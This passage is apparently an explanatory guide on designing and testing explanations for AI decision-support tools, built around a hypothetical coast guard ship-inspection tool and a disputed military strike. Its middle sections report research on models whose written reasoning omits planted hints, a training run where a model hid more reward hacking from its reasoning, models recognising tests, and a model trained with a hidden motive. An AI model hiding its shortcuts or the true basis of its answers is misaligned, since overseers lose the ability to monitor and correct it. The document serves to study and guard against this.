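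Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* recalls a similar disaster in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly using an outdated map. It argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target requires reasonably current data, so failing to check is itself a violation. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had failed in this duty over the school, and that the failure went beyond negligence.

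### What the software was supposed to catch

The extent to which artificial intelligence contributed is disputed. Centcom prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs. Maven cut much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

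Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users of such tools often form their own idea of what the tool does. Another person familiar with the matter said that since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and have already caught some anomalies.

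Just Security reports that earlier in the year, officials had thought it unlikely that an AI tool caused the error. Both positions can be true, because the wrong label was in the database years before Maven took it in, but people may still have trusted it more because they believed Maven had checked it. Maven also includes a language model, and it is not publicly known what part, if any, the model played in putting the school on the list.

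CNN's account and the officials' account are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources say senior commanders saw warnings and set them aside, while the officials say staff waited for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the warnings were in the databases and Maven did not pass them on, or if different people looked at different screens. Only the inquiry's report could settle this.

The Pentagon is not known to have released the inquiry's findings as of early December. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that the general in charge had submitted findings in April and that Centcom had kept them since. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official answered that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. In October, The Straits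 Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Nearly everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous sources.

The outdated data was only one of the failures. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It's unclear whether the team would have caught the mistake.

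### Rules for the ship tool's screen

The coast guard's contract already requires a source and a date of last confirmation beside each record. The date of the last edit is not a substitute, because copying a file or correcting a spelling resets it. Anyone who reviews a record should also have to mark it "still true", "changed" or "could not tell". In Minab, people looked at the building repeatedly, but the entry did not change.

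Records that raise no suspicion also need age warnings. A ship may have been sold to a smuggler since its ownership was last checked, and users wouldn't be alerted to that possibility if the tool put age warnings only on suspicious records. If a record has no date, the tool should treat it as too old.

The screen should name whoever first observed a fact as its source. If nobody knows who that was, it should show the source as unknown. If the flag and the watch-list entry both go back to one tip, the screen should show one source with two copies. When someone enters a remark in any of the coast guard's other systems, it has to reach the record it concerns. The simplest way is to give each ship and owner one identifier across all systems, and to mark a record "disputed" as soon as a remark contradicts it.

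The used-car experiment suggests that the screen should not show when assessments agree. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, along with what a conflict means for the system's reliability. Nobody has tested this yet, and officers would soon work out that an empty panel means agreement. Showing how often the advice has been wrong in similar cases (for example, "when radar and papers conflict, the advice has been wrong 4 times in 10") might help more, but the coast guard would first have to collect data from enough boardings to support the figure.

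The age limit can be calculated from the decay rate. If a share r of records goes out of date each year, and a record must still be correct with probability p, the limit in years is ln p / ln(1 − r). At a decay rate of 7 percent a year, a coast guard that wants 90 percent certainty has to confirm its flags about every 17 months, or about every seven weeks for 99 percent. The looser limit may be acceptable if an error would lead to a wasted boarding, but not if it would lead to a missile strike.

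Once a record is past its age limit, a warning is not enough. The system in Minab reportedly had warnings and required a senior officer's approval, but approving a stale record adds no information about it. The ship tool should treat the old flag as unknown and withhold its advice, showing "80 or 30, depending on the flag", until somebody enters the source and date of a new check. If the registry is closed and the ship is leaving, an officer can still decide to board, but the tool should store the reason and the officer's name, and keep the case marked "unconfirmed" wherever it goes next.

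Supervisors should count these exceptions. If most old records get through this way, either the limit is too strict for the decision or the coast guard has too few people to check old records. It's better to find that out before the busiest night of the year.

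## Explain a recommendation written by a language model

Suppose the coast guard replaces the formula with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model receives each ship's transponder log, registry entry, port reports and officers' notes. For one ship, it writes: "Inspect. The transponder was silent for nine hours near a known transfer point, and the registry flags the owner." Maven also includes a language model.

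The officer gets reasons in plain English without anyone having built an explanation program. But the model writes the reasons the same way it writes the recommendation, by producing text that fits, so they may not match what led to the recommendation. Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no stored rule to print. It may have based its recommendation on a colleague's note at the bottom of the file calling the ship "dodgy", and an explanation citing nine hours of silence would sound just as plausible.

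### Reasoning, justifications and citations

Screens put up to three kinds of text around such a recommendation, often without labels.

Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a "chain of thought". Each new word depends on everything the model has written so far, so the reasoning can change the answer. Companies now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

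A justification is an explanation the model writes after its answer, so it can't have produced the advice, although it may be accurate. If an officer types "why?", the reply is a justification. A tidied summary of the reasoning, which some companies show users in place of the original, is also a justification, because the model didn't use it to choose its answer.

The officer can check a citation without relying on the model, by opening the cited document, but can't check the model's reasoning or justifications this way. Even so, an accurate citation may have had no effect on the advice.

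The coast guard should at least label these on the screen, for instance "notes written before the advice" and "explanation written afterwards".

### Plant a hint and look for it in the reasoning

The usual test of whether written reasoning is faithful works like the planted white square in the photographs of fishing boats.

1. Run the model on 200 old files and store the advice.
2. Add one line to each file, such as "The duty commander thinks this ship should be inspected", and run the model again.
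3. Keep only the files where the advice changed to match the line.
4. Count how often the model gave the line as a factor in its reasoning.

If the line changes the advice in 50 files and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 40 percent. Language models can give different answers to the same file, so the tester should also rerun the unaltered files to see how often the advice changes without the line.

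Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They either suggested an answer in the question or arranged the worked examples so that the first option was always correct. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the suggestion or the order of the options.

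In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, data hidden in the question's formatting and a claim that the model had given a certain answer before. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so an officer shouldn't be reassured by notes that look thorough.

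Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 percent of the hinted runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Rates were lowest for reminders of an earlier answer (35.5 percent) and for users' opinions (53.9 percent). These are also the hints most likely to occur in an office, where files contain old advice and colleagues' remarks.

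The rate determines how much an officer can infer when the reasoning doesn't mention the commander's line. Suppose again that the line sways 50 files out of 200, or 25 percent, and that the reasoning mentions it only in files it swayed. At a rate of 40 percent, 180 files have no mention of the line, and it swayed 30 of those, so the officer's estimate that it swayed such a file falls only from 25 to 17 percent. At a rate of 90 percent, 155 files have no mention, and the line swayed 5 of those, or about 3 percent.

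Much also depends on whether the officer sees the reasoning at all. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 swayed answers from 12 open-weight models by where the hint came up:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of swayed answers |
|---|---|
| only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| in the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| only in the answer | 0.5% |
| nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88 percent for someone who also read the reasoning. This is a strong reason not to hide the reasoning to save space, though the officer will need a way to search it.

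The 88 percent looks better than most of Young's rates, probably because a bare mention is easier to achieve than an admission that the hint affected the answer. Counting admissions is also unreliable. Young reports that three classifiers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and that when the hint was a user's opinion, some of them agreed barely more often than chance. Coast guard staff should therefore read a sample themselves and decide what counts as an admission before they compare two vendors.

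How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A tester who planted only misleading notes would greatly overestimate how often the model acknowledges what influenced it, so some of the planted notes should be true.

The hint test covers only the cues that testers thought to plant. Testers can also change the reasoning itself. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2023 by cutting Claude's reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. For the ship, the tester would change "silent for nine hours" to "silent for twenty minutes" in the model's notes and let the model continue from there. If it still advises inspection, the length of the silence probably wasn't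 decisive, unless the model went back to the log and used the right figure.

### When training penalizes the reasoning

Developers can make a model's written reasoning look better without improving its behavior. During training, models sometimes reward hack, meaning they take shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of a run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

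The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They are from a small run that was not part of any model Google released. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

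These percentages measure different things, so it helps to put them on one scale. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61 percent improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

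Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. A coast guard should ask its vendor whether the model's reasoning was ever graded during training. It should also be careful about having the vendor retrain the model until officers like its notes, because that applies the same kind of pressure and may produce notes that please officers but don't reflect how the model reached its recommendation.

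A model's written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI systems could degrade as the technology develops.

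There is still a reasonable case for reading the notes. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a model's reasoning can be very useful for catching problems even when it's an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. An officer who finds the commander's opinion in the notes has good reason to discount the advice, though one who doesn't find it has learned much less.

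### Test each citation twice

Citations need one test for whether the document supports the sentence and another for whether the document influenced the advice, because a citation can fail either one.

To test support, the tester takes a sample of cited sentences, opens each source and judges whether it supports the sentence. A source can share words with a sentence without supporting it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking study, gives an example. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One source was an article explaining that a professor had *not* said this, and its headline contained the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested". The program that explained the system's uncertainty matched those words to the claim and counted them in its favor, although the whole headline counted against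 it.

To test whether a source influenced the recommendation, the tester removes it and reruns the model several times, because the answers vary. Suppose the model advises inspection in 19 runs out of 20 with the registry entry in the file. A fall to 5 out of 20 without the entry shows that it influenced the advice, while a fall to 18 gives no sign that it did. The tester should also try removing an unrelated document of the same length instead, in case the model is reacting to a shorter file.

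When a port report repeats the registry's flag on an owner, removing the registry entry alone may change nothing if either source is enough to produce the recommendation. Editing the entry often reveals more than deleting it. A tester can change "flagged" to "cleared" and run the model again. If the model still writes "the registry flags the owner", it is getting that claim from somewhere other than the registry entry.

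| | Removing the source changes the advice | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the sentence** | the officer can check the advice by checking this document | the sentence is true, but something else produced the advice, or another document repeats it |
| **The source doesn't support it** | the model misread a document that mattered | the citation is decoration |

The lower left cell is the main concern because the advice depends on a misreading. Correcting only the citation would leave the advice wrong.

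A citation can pass both tests and still point to a bad source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that language models respond to whether a source sounds methodical but not to whether its numbers are possible. On the paper's index, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of sources with valid ones for all four models compared. Letting the models reason before answering didn't help. So an officer can't assume that the model would notice if a port report claimed 31 inspections on a day when the port was closed.

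### Evidence beside the explanation

Warren and colleagues studied what people do when a system gives them both an explanation and the documents behind it. Their experiment, published in January 2026, recruited 208 native English speakers online and showed each of them eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, a second got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got neither. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. They had five minutes per claim to choose between using the system's verdict and doing more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

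| Group | Used the verdict when it was correct | Used it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| no explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups could all be due to chance. The researchers had expected the explanations of uncertainty to help most, but some participants found them contradictory. The study was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small rise in how often participants accepted wrong verdicts.

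Explanations made participants less likely to open every document for every claim. With an explanation, only 55 to 57 percent did so, compared with 83 percent without one. Participants still reported using the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and those who trusted the system less used the documents more. Some wrote that comparing the explanation with the documents showed them where the system had gone wrong.

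The result fits the experiment by Palod and colleagues, in which people who saw arguments but no sources accepted more answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence lets people judge the system more critically. Their experiment can't establish that because every group had the evidence, and testing it would have taken a fourth group without documents. There are other reasons for caution. In early trials people read the documents and ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the verdict. Choosing "do more research" also had no consequences for participants, whereas an officer who chooses it may lose the ship.

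For a designer, the more useful finding may be that all but three of the 208 people opened at least one document. In earlier studies, where systems linked to outside pages, people clicked the links only 10 to 28 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the higher rate partly to having the documents in the same window. So the ship tool's screen should show the registry entry, with the relevant line marked, instead of a link to the registry.

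It should also show who wrote the document. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the sources' names, and participants tried to guess them from the style and layout. Several took statistics as a sign of quality, which is similar to the weakness that *Trust, but Don't Verify* found in the models.

Jingyi Sun, who worked on the experiment, reprints it in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, with no new participants, so the finding still rests on one group of people doing one task. The thesis adds a framework for checking whether existing measures of faithful reasoning are reliable. The disagreement among Young's classifiers suggests that these measures are often unreliable.

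### Turn internal activity into words

Because a model's written reasoning may leave things out, developers can try to read its internal activity instead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a tool for this that uses three copies of a language model. Researchers take an activation, which is a list of numbers, from the copy they want to study at one point in a text. A second copy describes the activation in English, and a third tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, on the theory that a description that makes this possible must contain most of the information in the activation.

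Anthropic used the tool to look for things that Claude did not write. One test checked whether Claude would do damage while writing code, such as deleting important files. In that test, the descriptions contained signs 16 percent of the time that Claude was treating the task as a test, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26 percent on a standard coding benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations.

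In another trial, researchers had trained a model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated investigators found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and less than 3 percent without it. The tool clearly helped, but at least 85 percent of attempts with it still failed.

A tool like this might show the coast guard that the commander's opinion was active in the model while it wrote about nine hours of silence. That would be a reason to investigate, but someone would still have to delete the opinion and rerun the model to find out whether it changed the advice.

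The descriptions can also be false and sometimes include made-up details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch these by checking the text, but they can't check a description of the model's internal reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training explicitly rewards descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being faithful. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

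The other obstacle is the amount of text the tool must generate, which is hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for each activation. A ship's file of 1,000 words has about 1,300 tokens, so describing one activation per token, at 300 tokens per description, would produce about 390,000 tokens of commentary on a single ship.

By December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors built on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey writes that this translation is proving workable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey adds that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defense, which seems right given the failure rates above. For now, an officer shouldn't see the tools' output at all, because a sentence that begins "the model was thinking" will convince people far more than its accuracy warrants.

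### Let the formula do the scoring

The coast guard can avoid part of the problem by giving the language model a smaller job. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into code or logical rules and an ordinary program then works out the answer. In the ship tool, the model could similarly read the file and fill in two values, G = 1 and F = 1, each with the sentence it relied on. The old formula would then give the score of 80. The officer could follow every step from the two values to the advice, whatever the model writes about them.

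The model can still get a value wrong. It might misread "receiver down for maintenance, 02:00 to 11:00" as nine hours of silence by the ship. But the officer has only one value and one sentence to compare. Software can confirm that the sentence appears word for word in the log, and developers can measure how often the model fills in G and F correctly on old files with known answers.

Young points out that this method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols, such as whether a captain's account of the voyage makes sense. The model can raise that question in a separate note to the officer, which includes the conflicting passages and adds no points to the score.

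## Put the explanation before operators and measure what it changes

An explanation can describe the model perfectly and still lead officers to worse decisions. The coast guard can find out whether it does only by testing officers on ships for which it already knows the correct answer, including some where the system's advice is wrong, and comparing their decisions with and without the explanation.

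### Count four outcomes

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of over-reliance in which lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of under-reliance from 1988. By its account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this and shot the plane down.

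Suppose officers decide whether to inspect 100 ships, and the tool's advice is right for 80 of them. Without an explanation, officers accept 80 percent of the right advice and override 40 percent of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 90 percent of the right advice and override 30 percent of the wrong advice.

| Outcome | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right advice accepted | 64 | 72 |
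| right advice rejected | 16 | 8 |
| wrong advice overridden | 8 | 6 |
| wrong advice accepted | 12 | 14 |
| **correct decisions** | **72** | **78** |

A developer could truthfully advertise that the explanation raises officers' accuracy from 72 to 78 percent. But officers catch fewer of the tool's errors when they see the explanation, and they would have scored 80 percent by always following the tool. To be more accurate than the tool, they have to reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones.

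Officers accepted more advice with the explanation, but they didn't get any better at telling right advice from wrong. Acceptance rose from 80 to 90 percent for right advice and from 60 to 70 percent for wrong advice, so the gap stayed at 20 points. Accepting more of both raises the score as long as the tool is right more often than it is wrong. If the tool were right for only 40 ships out of 100, the same percentages would lower the score from 56 to 54.

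The score also gives every mistake the same weight. In targeting, accepting wrong advice to strike a school is much worse than rejecting right advice to strike a depot, which can wait a day. If accepting wrong advice does c times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm is 12c + 16 without the explanation and 14c + 8 with it, so the explanation reduces harm only if c is below 4. For the ship tool, wrongly accepting advice to inspect wastes a boarding, but wrongly accepting advice not to inspect lets a smuggler go, so the coast guard should count the outcomes separately for each kind of advice.

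### Seeing the formula can hide the mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. Both groups saw the same predicted prices, so any difference in what they did came from the display.

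People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. On ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other people did, although most would have done better by copying the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. More worryingly, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

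The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants got a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the formula made essentially no difference.

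This weakens the argument that readable models are safer because people can follow them. An officer who checks that 10 + 20 + 10 + 40 makes 80 may not notice that the ship is in dry dock, where a silent transponder means nothing. The participants were members of the public using one kind of model, and a trained officer might do better. But the formula was about as simple as a model can be, and seeing it still made the model's mistakes harder to notice.

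### Compare with the tool's own accuracy

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that the AI in those studies was much better than the people, so anything that made people copy it more would have helped. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's answers and explanations, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time.

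Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from law school admission tests. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI did no better, at 88 percent.

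That average combines two effects that canceled each other out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The opposite happened on the book reviews, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there on their own.

The confidence figure was hard to improve on. The AI was wrong about 7 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was less confident (28 percent), but only 1 of the other 25 (4 percent). A list of influential words doesn't show people which advice is more likely to be wrong. The researchers also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever confidence was low. People then agreed less with the doubtful advice, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

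*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

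What mattered more was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one pair of tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the same interface and an equally accurate AI produced opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
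| identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, a coast guard should find out how well its officers do without the tool before it spends money on explaining the tool.

### Doctors who saw heat maps

Professionals might use explanations better than people recruited online do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. In one of the more reliable studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 percent. If every surgeon read every scan at each stage, the prediction accounts for about 45 more correct readings out of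 875 and the heat map for about 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gain from the prediction may also be partly due to reading the scans a second time.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 trial in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues tested what happens when the model is biased. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own. A normal model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The difference between these two drops, 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, was not statistically significant. The heat maps sometimes showed that the model was relying on something irrelevant, but most clinicians still did not reject its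 advice.

In a smaller study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians whether they agreed with predictions about which COVID patients needed a hospital bed. Each case came with three kinds of explanation. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. They agreed with 86 percent of the predictions on average, so they must have agreed with at least 72 percent of the wrong ones. This doesn't show that the explanations were to blame, because there was no comparison group without them. "Wrong" also meant only that the prediction differed from the hospital's decision at the time, which a clinician could reasonably disagree with.

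In laboratory studies, doctors act on AI advice. Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested an AI with explanations in real time in a working hospital. The 45 emergency physicians in that study saw accurate predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

Opinions of explanations are much more favorable than these results. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six studies tested whether clinicians would accept wrong predictions. Explanations improved safety in two of those, worsened it in two, and had mixed or no effects in the other two. Both improvements came from displays designed to make doctors hesitate. A vendor's survey showing that users trust the tool more is therefore no evidence of safety, and may be a sign that they rely on it too much.

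### Make checking cheaper

In some experiments, explanations did reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people choose how much effort to spend. An operator can accept the advice with almost no effort, redo the task, or use the explanation to check the advice. If checking takes as long as redoing the task, the operator has little reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why explanations didn't reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments. For example, adding up the calories of each ingredient that an AI lists is about as much work as estimating the calories in the photographed meal.

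In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. A maze suits this kind of test because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. With easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. With harder mazes, people who had explanations accepted fewer wrong exits than people who had only the answer. Explanations that were easier to follow helped more, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

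The same reasoning applies to boarding ships. Suppose a pointless boarding wastes three hours of a crew's time, the tool's advice is wrong one time in five, and checking catches 60 percent of the errors. A check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 180 = 21.6 minutes. If checking means spending half an hour with the raw transponder log and the ownership papers, it isn't worth doing, and a sensible officer accepts the advice. If the screen names the old flag as the record to check, and a phone call to the registry takes four minutes, checking saves more time than it takes. If the screen instead shows a bar chart that takes a minute to read but gives no way to find out whether the flag is correct, the officer still needs half an hour to check.

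The calculation also shows why people stop checking good tools. If the advice is wrong only one time in fifty, a check saves about two minutes on average, and even the phone call isn't worth making. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Checking is worth more when an error could kill people, but an operator who has made hundreds of uneventful checks may still come to act as if it weren't. In such cases, the organization has to require the check and allow time for it.

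It also matters whether the operator can use the information in an explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a study of insulin doses, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that explained advice made junior clinicians significantly more accurate but hardly changed the accuracy of senior ones. Both groups became more confident, which is not obviously an improvement for the senior clinicians.

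Experience with the tool's mistakes may help too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and looked at whether participants were told the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. With explanations but no feedback, people working with the AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

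No experiment in the set deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every question, and their explanations still didn't help more than the confidence figure alone. But the idea that feedback helps makes sense, since an operator who never learns when the tool was wrong can't learn what a wrong answer looks like.

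### Displays built on situation awareness

Researchers who design displays for pilots and drone operators have had more success than those who study explanations of single predictions. They start from situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Jessie Chen and colleagues turned this into a model of what a machine should display, with three levels. For the ship tool it might look like this, with an invented track record:

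| Level | What the operator learns | What the officer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | what the system recommends | Inspect. Score 80. |
| 2 | why | Transponder silent and owner flagged. One alone would not be enough. |
| 3 | what to expect, and how uncertain it is | 4 in 10 boardings at this score found contraband. If the three-year-old flag is wrong, the score is 30. |

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which operators worked with a software agent that recommended plans. Adding level 2 increased correct acceptance of the agent's plans by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. Adding uncertainty increased correct acceptance by another 2 percent and correct rejection by 14 percent.

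If these are percentage points, applying them to the 100 ships shows how this result differs from the one in the earlier table. Officers who began by accepting 80 percent of the right advice and overriding 40 percent of the wrong advice would reach 91 and 52 percent with level 2, and 93 and 66 percent with level 3. They would make about 83 correct decisions with level 2 and 88 with level 3, compared with 80 for the tool alone. Most of the gain from level 2 to level 3 comes from overriding more of the wrong advice.

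The uncertainty in level 3, like the confidence figure in the beer reviews, shows people when the advice is more likely to fail, which a list of influential inputs usually does not. Level 3 also suits the argument about the effort of checking, because from "if the flag is wrong, the score is 30" the officer can see which record to check and how the result would affect the score.

The National Academies committee also cites a review of 15 studies that found significant benefits from transparent displays. The committee cautions that the studies showed operators very different information, so nobody can yet say which information is worth displaying. Most of the studies it cites found that more transparency didn't make operators feel busier, but at least one, on displaying uncertainty, found that it did.

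The committee thinks that operators generally can't absorb long explanations when they are busy, so a fast operation calls for the short display.

### Have the operator judge first

Another way to get people to think is to delay the advice. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. An interface might make the user wait before seeing the explanation, or ask for the user's own answer before showing any advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, but also how often they accepted right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so if coast guard officers chose their own screen, they might well pick one they perform worse with.

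Asking for the operator's own answer first also makes the four outcomes easier to measure. If an officer decides to inspect a ship and the tool agrees, nobody can tell from the final decision whether the advice made a difference. If officers answer both before and after seeing the advice, the coast guard can count how often it changed their minds in each direction.

Kahn and colleagues used this design to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, said to come from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice came without explanations.

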